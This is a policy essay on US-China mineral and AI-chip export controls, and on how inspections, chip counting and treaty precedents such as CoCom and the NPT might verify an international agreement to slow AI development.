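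BIS gave no substantive reason for extending its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes the extension to the trade truce, under which Washington suspended the rule in exchange for Beijing pausing its rare earth controls. Subsidiaries of listed companies posed the same risk of evasion in November 2025 as they had in September, so the suspension is good evidence that the US government will trade away a security control. But BIS did not repeal the rule, and Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) advises companies to prepare for its return.

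| China's measure | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users, December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and rules for foreign-made goods, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

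The remaining measures still restrict trade considerably. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reported in November 2026 that rare earth shipments were far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Ford still had supply problems after the truce, according to HotNews.ro's *Telefoane, mașini sau baterii. Cum poate strangula China economiile occidentale*. China can slow exports without breaking its promise to suspend a particular rule, because officials decide each licence separately.

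### Did China answer the November chip rule?

The suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban was due to end on 27 November 2026, eleven days after BIS announced its new rule on rented computing. China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the ministry called the rule contrary to the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures "if the US persists". Letting the ban return would have been an easy way to carry out the threat.

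Instead, the ministry extended the suspension on 24 November until 27 January 2027. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, described this as continued goodwill. But Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that Beijing had only prolonged a pause in restrictions on the United States and had not dismantled its system of controls.

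On 30 November China announced export controls on advanced humanoid robots and related technology, to take effect on 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes them as a reply to America's July restrictions on foreign robots, and the Commerce Ministry did not present them as an answer to the chip rule. The ministry did borrow the American method of setting performance thresholds. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) reports that the controls apply only to robots that meet them, such as a speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour.

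By the start of December, China had threatened to retaliate for the chip rule but had not announced any measure that it tied to the rule. It may have needed more time. After the United States expanded its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, China waited two weeks before putting ten American organisations on its export control list. China also restricted 46 American firms from government procurement, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026).

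China also had reasons to wait. An economist quoted by NDTV said that restoring the rare earth controls would destroy the truce, and that Beijing needed to negotiate with the friendlier parts of Trump's administration before the December summit in Miami. BIS had also left some room to change its rule. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives 18 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments, eight days after the truce ends. China would lose some of its bargaining power if it retaliated before BIS decided whether to revise the rule.

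### How long the leverage lasts

The United States could probably replace Chinese gallium within a few years if it paid enough. Schnebele estimates that idle plants outside China, Japan and Russia could make about 100,000 kilograms a year, more than five times American consumption. Some closed over a decade ago and may need expensive repairs. Companies have also announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* describes one at Alcoa's Wagerup alumina refinery in Western Australia. The Pentagon is investing about $174 million in an Australian gallium plant, according to UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons*.

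In the United States, the Pentagon has also granted $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium from industrial waste. The process has to work there before anyone can build a larger plant. New producers need customers who will stay with them if Chinese companies cut prices. Those companies have about 700,000 kilograms of unused annual capacity, enough to overwhelm all the new projects at once.

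Stockpiles could cover the gap while new plants are under construction. American users held about 3,400 kilograms of gallium at the end of 2025, enough for roughly nine weeks. A year's supply would have cost only about $11 million at that year's average import price. American companies also import gallium arsenide wafers. They imported 110,000 kilograms of these in 2025, containing roughly 53,000 kilograms of gallium, which makes up about 48 per cent of the compound. A stockpile of gallium metal would not help a company that needs wafers unless someone could make them from the metal.

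One plant in New York recovers gallium from the scrap left over from making devices, but American companies do not yet recover any from discarded electronics. This limits how much recycling can add to supply in an emergency, because the amount of factory scrap depends on how much gallium is coming in.

China's leverage over germanium is weaker because the United States already had other suppliers. TrueSource Metals reports that Belgium provided 41 per cent of US germanium imports from 2021 to 2024 and China 23 per cent. USGS's *Germanium* (2025) describes an agreement between a Belgian processor and a company in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to recover germanium from old mine waste. This avoids the years needed to open a new mine, but the germanium still has to be refined.

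Previous attempts suggest that Chinese rare earths will take the longest to replace. China restricted exports to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and prices soared. The American company Molycorp rebuilt production at a mine in California, but prices fell again and the company went bankrupt in 2015. Sixteen years after the 2010 crisis, China still does more than 90 per cent of rare earth refining.

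American defence companies have also had a long time to prepare. *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article in RealClearDefense, traces the ban on Chinese rare earth magnets in military equipment to a defence law for 2019. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027, and trade associations are asking for delays. The article accuses companies of avoiding investment, while an industry association argues that qualifying a new source can take up to two years because manufacturers must show that the replacement material works in each part. Companies may be exaggerating the difficulty, but they can't begin those tests until somebody produces the material.

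China is also trying to make diversification harder. The ten organisations it listed in June 2026 included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies central to American plans to rebuild the industry. In *China Hits Back*, Shanghai Metals Market judged the listing largely symbolic for exports of Chinese magnets, but expected it to delay American projects and raise their costs. China's suspended October rules on processing equipment follow the same strategy as US controls on lithography machines, which is to stop the other country from building factories that would replace its imports.

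Export controls also encourage the industries they are meant to hold back, as the American controls did for Huawei. UA.News, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that yttrium oxide from outside China cost 60 per cent more than yttrium oxide from all sources. That premium gives new refiners a reason to invest if they expect it to last. Each time China extends a suspension, they have less reason to expect this and find it harder to raise money. China will therefore probably keep much of its leverage over dysprosium, terbium and yttrium into the 2030s, even if it loses its leverage over gallium sooner.

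### A bargaining item or a reason to keep agreements

The mineral controls are a problem for anyone who relies on an American lead in AI, because they give a president a reason to loosen chip controls that is unrelated to the danger from AI. The affiliates rule shows how this can happen. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark that the H20 licences were part of a rare earth deal suggests that the mineral controls can also affect chip sales directly.

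China's leverage has limits. Its mineral controls did not stop BIS from restricting rented computing in November 2026, and China did not reimpose its ban when it had the chance a week later. The United States has also kept the central controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines throughout the truce. So far it has mostly traded the newest or least settled parts of its policy. A longer or more damaging shortage might persuade it to trade more.

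The same events can also support a more hopeful view of an agreement with China. Each country can quickly hurt the other by stopping sales, so both have a reason to keep a deal even if neither trusts the other. Ryan Hass, who advised President Obama on China, said in The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) that Beijing wanted to prolong the "fragile stability" as long as it could. The truce has lasted over a year, despite Chinese sanctions on American mining companies, new American chip controls and a scandal at Nvidia.

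This mutual dependence discourages the two governments from breaking an agreement only while both countries still need the trade. Suppose breaking an agreement would bring a government a one-off gain worth 3, while each further year of trade with the other country is worth 1. If the government expects to depend on that trade for another ten years, it would lose 10 by breaking the agreement, so it has good reason to comply. If its new factories will be ready in two years, it would lose only 2 and come out ahead by breaking the agreement. The United States is spending money to replace Chinese refineries, and China is spending far more to replace American chips, so both are shortening the period in which the threat of a cut-off can deter either from breaking an agreement.

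The truce has also shown that a government can technically keep its word while delivering little. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told reporters that China had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once, according to HeadTopics, which adds that holding back concessions gives Beijing leverage if Washington becomes tougher. That approach can keep both sides negotiating for years, but it gives American companies little confidence in their supply of rare earths. Extensions of only two months at a time also give them little reason to stop looking for other suppliers.

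## Could the same tools support a coordinated slowdown?

A limit on AI development would be much harder to check than a truce over minerals, where manufacturers notice when magnet shipments stop. If an American or Chinese company secretly trained a model above an agreed size, outsiders might not find out until the company released it, and perhaps not even then. Each government would want good evidence that the other was complying before restraining its own developers.

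### What a verified limit requires

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that anyone with enough computing power to break an agreement must be under supervision. Inspectors would have to bring new chips into supervised sites, find existing chips outside them, and make sure nobody misuses the supervised ones. The US and Chinese governments would also have to agree on a limit and on what happens if someone breaks it.

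A coordinated slowdown needs a limit that inspectors can measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold, above which developers would face audits of their models, security and management. Inspectors can work out whether a cluster could have passed the threshold if they know how many chips it has and how long the chips have been running. A limit on how fast AI systems improve their own successors would address a more direct danger, but nobody knows how to measure that from outside a company.

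Counting chips doesn't require new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit a data centre, match each chip to a unique identifier and install cameras to see that nobody removes any. Governments could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. Checking a random sample would often be enough. If a company declares 10,000 chips and has secretly moved 5 per cent of them, the chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one missing chip is:

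**1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%**

Inspections only work if the inspectors have an accurate list of the machines and the machines are real. In the Super Micro smuggling case, the defendants allegedly filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends testing whether the equipment runs.

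Electricity use can reveal undeclared chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws roughly 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If the owner declares that many but the computer halls draw 20 megawatts, inspectors have reason to look for another 6,000 chips.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require countries to accept continuous checks inside declared data centres. One method is to limit how quickly chips can exchange data. Training a large model across many chips requires constant communication between them, so slow connections make it impractical, but the chips can still answer users' questions with existing models. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to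 switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm that the chips stayed off.

Inspectors could also repeat part of a developer's work:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, with a record of the data it used.
2. The inspectors choose an interval at random.
3. They start from the saved copy, run the same training on the same data, and compare the result with the next copy.

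A close match is good evidence that the developer did what it declared. But the developer may not want to show its model and data to a foreign government. Inspectors also need separate evidence that the declared work accounts for all the chips' running time.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would need large investments in new monitoring equipment.

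### Finding what nobody declared

Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably spot sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, mainly because their cooling equipment is visible. Satellites may miss smaller sites. If training costs keep falling fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a site with 2,500 H100s could train next year a model that takes 10,000 today. That site might look like an ordinary warehouse in satellite images.

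Other records can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but that its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total. Governments could do better with tax files, customs records and spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds construction suppliers' documents, infrared images and inspections of suspicious buildings. A developer could defeat a search for large buildings by spreading its training over many small clusters, but whistleblowers and records of who received each chip would still help.

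Monitoring declared chips would leave a gap even if inspectors made no mistakes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers at a small secret site could develop better algorithms and then use them to train a model there.

### What the export controls supply

| Requirement | Closest existing tool | What it supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed limit | BIS performance thresholds | A common way to score chips | A limit on training, accepted by both countries |
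| A count of chips | Licence files and monthly export reports | Past shipments to some buyers | Current stocks, chips in the United States, Chinese-made chips |
| Their location | Customer checks and reply-delay tests | Evidence about some exported chips | A duty to use the tests, and China's consent |
| Evidence of use | Buyers' statements about end use | A declared purpose | Readings from the machines, logs, inspectors on site |
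| A way to find hidden sites | Smuggling investigations | Leads on diverted chips | A right to inspect suspicious sites in either country |
| A response to breaches | Licence refusals, fines, the Entity List | A way to stop new American supplies | An agreed procedure, and a penalty for American breaches |

The tools are most useful for locating chips and least useful for finding out what the chips compute. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and reply-delay tests as highly effective, but give a low rating to checking whether a buyer's declared use fits its line of business. A slowdown agreement would depend on evidence of how chips are used, because companies could legally own large clusters and only certain uses would be forbidden.

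Existing records are a poor substitute for an inventory because BIS's files show what companies have shipped, but not what is still on site. BIS used to require approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but it removed that approval scheme in November 2026. Export filings are also confidential, so under present practice a Chinese official could not use them to check an American claim about chip exports.

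The controls are also one-sided, because China never agreed to them and they don't limit training in American data centres. China would have no reason to accept a limit that inspectors enforced only in Chinese data centres.

A slowdown agreement might still need export controls, but aimed at different countries. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which three include export controls on AI chips and two include controls on chipmaking equipment. In the system they describe, members would refuse to send chips outside the supervised area. A US-China slowdown would require China to be inside that area. Chinese officials would then help deny chips to outsiders, and American officials would have to allow chips to go to inspected Chinese sites.

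### What would make a chip check acceptable to China

The two governments would have to apply the same checks to each other. Chinese inspectors, or inspectors from a body China trusted, would need access to American data centres. This would probably require a new American law or a treaty. American companies would object that inspectors might steal their secrets, and Chinese companies would have the same fear.

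Both sides would also need to examine the monitoring equipment and confirm what it can't do. China's internet regulator complained in 2025 about possible backdoors in Nvidia's chips, and some verification proposals would add them deliberately. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. Almost no Chinese official would accept a switch that only Washington could use. A reply-delay test that only measured distance would be easier to accept, especially if China operated some of the servers and its engineers could inspect the software and hardware.

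A coordinated slowdown would also have to cover Chinese-made chips, and BIS can't make Huawei install an American security circuit. Devices outside the chips could measure power use and network traffic no matter which company made the chips. It is still uncertain whether these devices could detect every kind of violation. Their political advantage is that neither country has to trust circuits the other has hidden inside a chip.

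*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a mutually verified data centre for some checks. Engineers from both countries would examine the building and its machines until they trusted them. A developer could then send encrypted records there for testing, and the other government would receive the result without seeing the model. Building the data centre would take time, and someone would have to decide which tests it could run.

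The US-China dialogue on AI announced in September 2026 would be an obvious place to start this work. The Institute for Progress recommends using it to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress. Engineers could test equipment on a few old servers before either government agrees to limit anything.

### CoCom: an embargo beside arms control

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) at the end of 1949. Officials met in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and civilian technology with military uses. No treaty bound the members. They made decisions unanimously, and each enforced the lists under its own law. CoCom eventually had 17 members, including Japan, and restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China.

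The Soviet Union had no part in writing CoCom's embargo lists, and CoCom had no inspectors counting either side's weapons. Moscow responded to the embargo by buying through front companies, stealing designs and copying Western machines. The embargo probably slowed Soviet work on computers, though poor Soviet economic planning makes it hard to say by how much.

Limits that bound both superpowers came from separate negotiations. In the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s, they argued over how many inspections each country should allow per year. War on the Rocks describes the proposed numbers as political judgements about acceptable uncertainty, not seismological calculations. The two sides failed to agree, so the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive checks. AI negotiators might similarly limit very large data centres and leave out small ones.

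In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which placed American inspectors outside a missile plant in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside one in Utah. That year, Congress was also debating how to punish Toshiba for its subsidiary's breach of CoCom's export rules. An embargo can therefore coexist with reciprocal inspections. But the two countries agreed to the inspections because both wanted to remove a class of missiles, and CoCom had little to do with that decision.

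CoCom used access to technology as a reward in its last years. From 1990 it offered easier terms to Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia if they protected Western goods against diversion and let the goods be checked. Hungary came off the restricted list in 1992. This is an encouraging example of loosening export controls in exchange for verification, but these countries had already stopped being adversaries.

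CoCom closed in 1994, and two years later Russia became a founding member of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Countries that CoCom had targeted now agreed on lists of controlled exports with the countries that had enforced its controls. But this happened after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Wassenaar doesn't inspect its members or limit what they build. China never joined. Because the members decide by consensus, Russia has been able to obstruct new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

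Shared lists can also disappear when countries need them most. The first large international agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses dates from 1909, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Its central concept broke down five years later, in the First World War.

### The nuclear bargain

US nuclear policy also began by denying other countries the technology. In 1946 Congress cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed instead that countries receive civilian nuclear technology and accept international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to provide that supervision.

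The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this into a general bargain. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons accepted inspections of their nuclear material, including material they produced themselves. In return they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. Exporters may sell reactors and fuel to those countries only if the IAEA can inspect them. After India used a Canadian-supplied reactor to make plutonium for its 1974 explosion, exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members, so two rivals worked together to restrict nuclear exports to other countries.

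The inspections depend on careful accounting. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for the amount someone might need for a bomb. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's methods one by one with what AI inspectors might need. The accounting transfers well to chips, but a fixed benchmark doesn't, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

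The system has also failed to find hidden sites. Iraq accepted inspections of its declared material while secretly working to enrich uranium elsewhere, and inspectors learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Stronger rules followed in 1997, giving inspectors wider access to undeclared sites. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

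| | CoCom | Nuclear non-proliferation | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The exporting allies | Treaty members and exporters | The United States, with help from allies |
| Do restricted countries agree? | No | Yes, if they join the treaty | No |
| What restricted countries get | Nothing, until CoCom's last years | Civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Some older chips |
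| Are there inspections? | Only of some exported goods | Yes, inside countries that join | Only of some exported goods |
| Must the leading powers limit themselves? | No | They must negotiate, but keep their weapons | No |

The chip controls resemble CoCom on nearly every row, though they are less collective because BIS often acts first and then asks its allies to follow. The most promising similarity to the nuclear system is the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, which allows sales in return for security conditions and information about users. A later version could allow sales of better chips to Chinese data centres that admitted permanent inspectors. Nuclear policy moved from denial to verification in roughly this way, as exporters made inspections a condition of selling goods that buyers wanted.

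A serious weakness of the comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that inspections under the treaty mainly cover countries that have given up nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both build advanced AI and neither has agreed to give anything up. The treaty might be a suitable model for a later agreement in which the two countries jointly stopped others from building dangerous systems. An agreement to limit their own laboratories would be closer to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which put inspectors in both the United States and the Soviet Union.

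### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

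Washington could pay for better monitoring equipment and test it with Chinese engineers regardless of its export controls, including whatever it decides about selling H200s. Some of the work would overlap with enforcing those controls, since both require ways to locate chips and identify their users.

Export controls are a central part of the plan that Anthropic's chief executive published two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent them on alignment. He asks for three things:

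1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Governments should require this, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for them.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States and other democracies would attempt this as far as they could verify it.

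The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would start with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI systems improving themselves might come later. Meanwhile, he would keep the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, act against smuggling and remote access, and try to widen the American lead over three to five years. He thinks that lead would give both countries more room to negotiate.

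In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) still describes the international step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Most of the essay is about American legislation. His June essay listed export controls among policies that he said "preserve optionality", meaning they leave governments more choices later.

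Critics see a conflict between asking China to cooperate and trying to leave it further behind. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a mathematical model of a two-player race, in which the follower may speed up when the leader pauses. In that model, the follower stops speeding up if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is reduced. The article criticizes Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing. Chip controls can still matter outside the model, because a follower without enough chips may be unable to overtake the leader even if it wants to.

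The same article questions whether anyone could enforce a speed limit. Satellites could count missiles for the arms agreements of the 1970s, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei's embedded evaluators could tell the difference. China would have to let evaluators it trusted into its own companies, and each government would have to believe what the evaluators in the other country reported.

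The Toda Peace Institute makes a related criticism of Amodei's June essay, which compares AI to nuclear weapons but proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and restrict adversaries, leaving universal membership for later. Such a coalition would be much closer to CoCom than to the nuclear treaty. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that, after the September essay, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Global Times might have attacked any American plan, but the chip controls made this accusation easy to make.

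People who want a slowdown also disagree about what should come first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development and look for ways to slow China down only if the talks failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree largely because they have different views of how hard alignment is.

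ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers a way to slow down without an agreement. The plan relies on Chinese companies needing new American models to learn from. It estimates that these companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. The gap might therefore not shrink much if American companies held back new models for six months of testing. Limiting the computing power American companies use for research would shrink the lead more. The plan needs no Chinese inspectors, but it relies on China staying short of chips, and the slowdown can last only as long as the lead allows.

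### Trading the controls for inspections

Supporters of the controls can accept that denying China chips does not verify a slowdown and still want to keep the controls as something to trade. China would like better chips and chipmaking machines, and an American president could offer them in return for inspections that China would otherwise refuse. If Washington gave up the controls first, it would have less to offer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and colleagues recommend extending the American lead to increase US leverage in negotiations, while also paying for verification technology and preparing for diplomacy.

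Such a trade would work only while China valued the chips more than it disliked the inspections. Suppose access to the chips is worth 10 to China today, avoiding inspections is worth 6, and the value of access falls by 1 each year as Huawei improves. A deal is possible now, but after four years China has no reason to accept one. Waiting three to five years to build a bigger lead could use up most or all of that time. The value of access may fall more slowly, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia in 2028, and chips could become more valuable as AI does more work. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

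The order of the exchange also matters, because the United States can't easily recover 100,000 chips once Nvidia has delivered them, while China can expel the inspectors the next day. Washington could reduce this risk by delivering the chips in small batches, each after a successful inspection. Renting out computing power would be safer still, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer at once. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS can approve large rentals case by case and could in principle attach verification conditions to them.

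A more basic objection is that the US government might never make this trade. A president who believes the United States is winning has little reason to accept limits on American companies, and a larger lead could strengthen that belief. Trump has said he won't put on the brakes, and he reportedly answered Amodei's September proposal by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A strict version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would also take the decision about exporting the best chips away from the president.

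Washington has been quite willing to trade its controls, which is a little different from what this objection predicts. It allowed H20 sales in connection with a deal on rare earths, took a share of the revenue, and suspended the affiliates rule to preserve the truce. When the H20 decision was announced, some China hawks assumed that Trump was seeking concessions before trade talks, according to Phenomenal World (2025). None of these trades gave inspectors access to a Chinese data centre. If they continue, the United States may have given away much of what China wants by the time a president decides to ask for verification.

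A serious accident could change what both governments want. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security company Gladstone AI, expects an AI incident that kills many people to bring Trump and Xi into direct talks. He rules out a formal treaty because the Senate would have to approve it, and warns that nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. The leaders could order an immediate pause anyway. Inspectors could count chips and confirm that the largest declared sites had no power, which would require access but little new equipment. They would have much more trouble proving that neither country had kept a few thousand chips running elsewhere.
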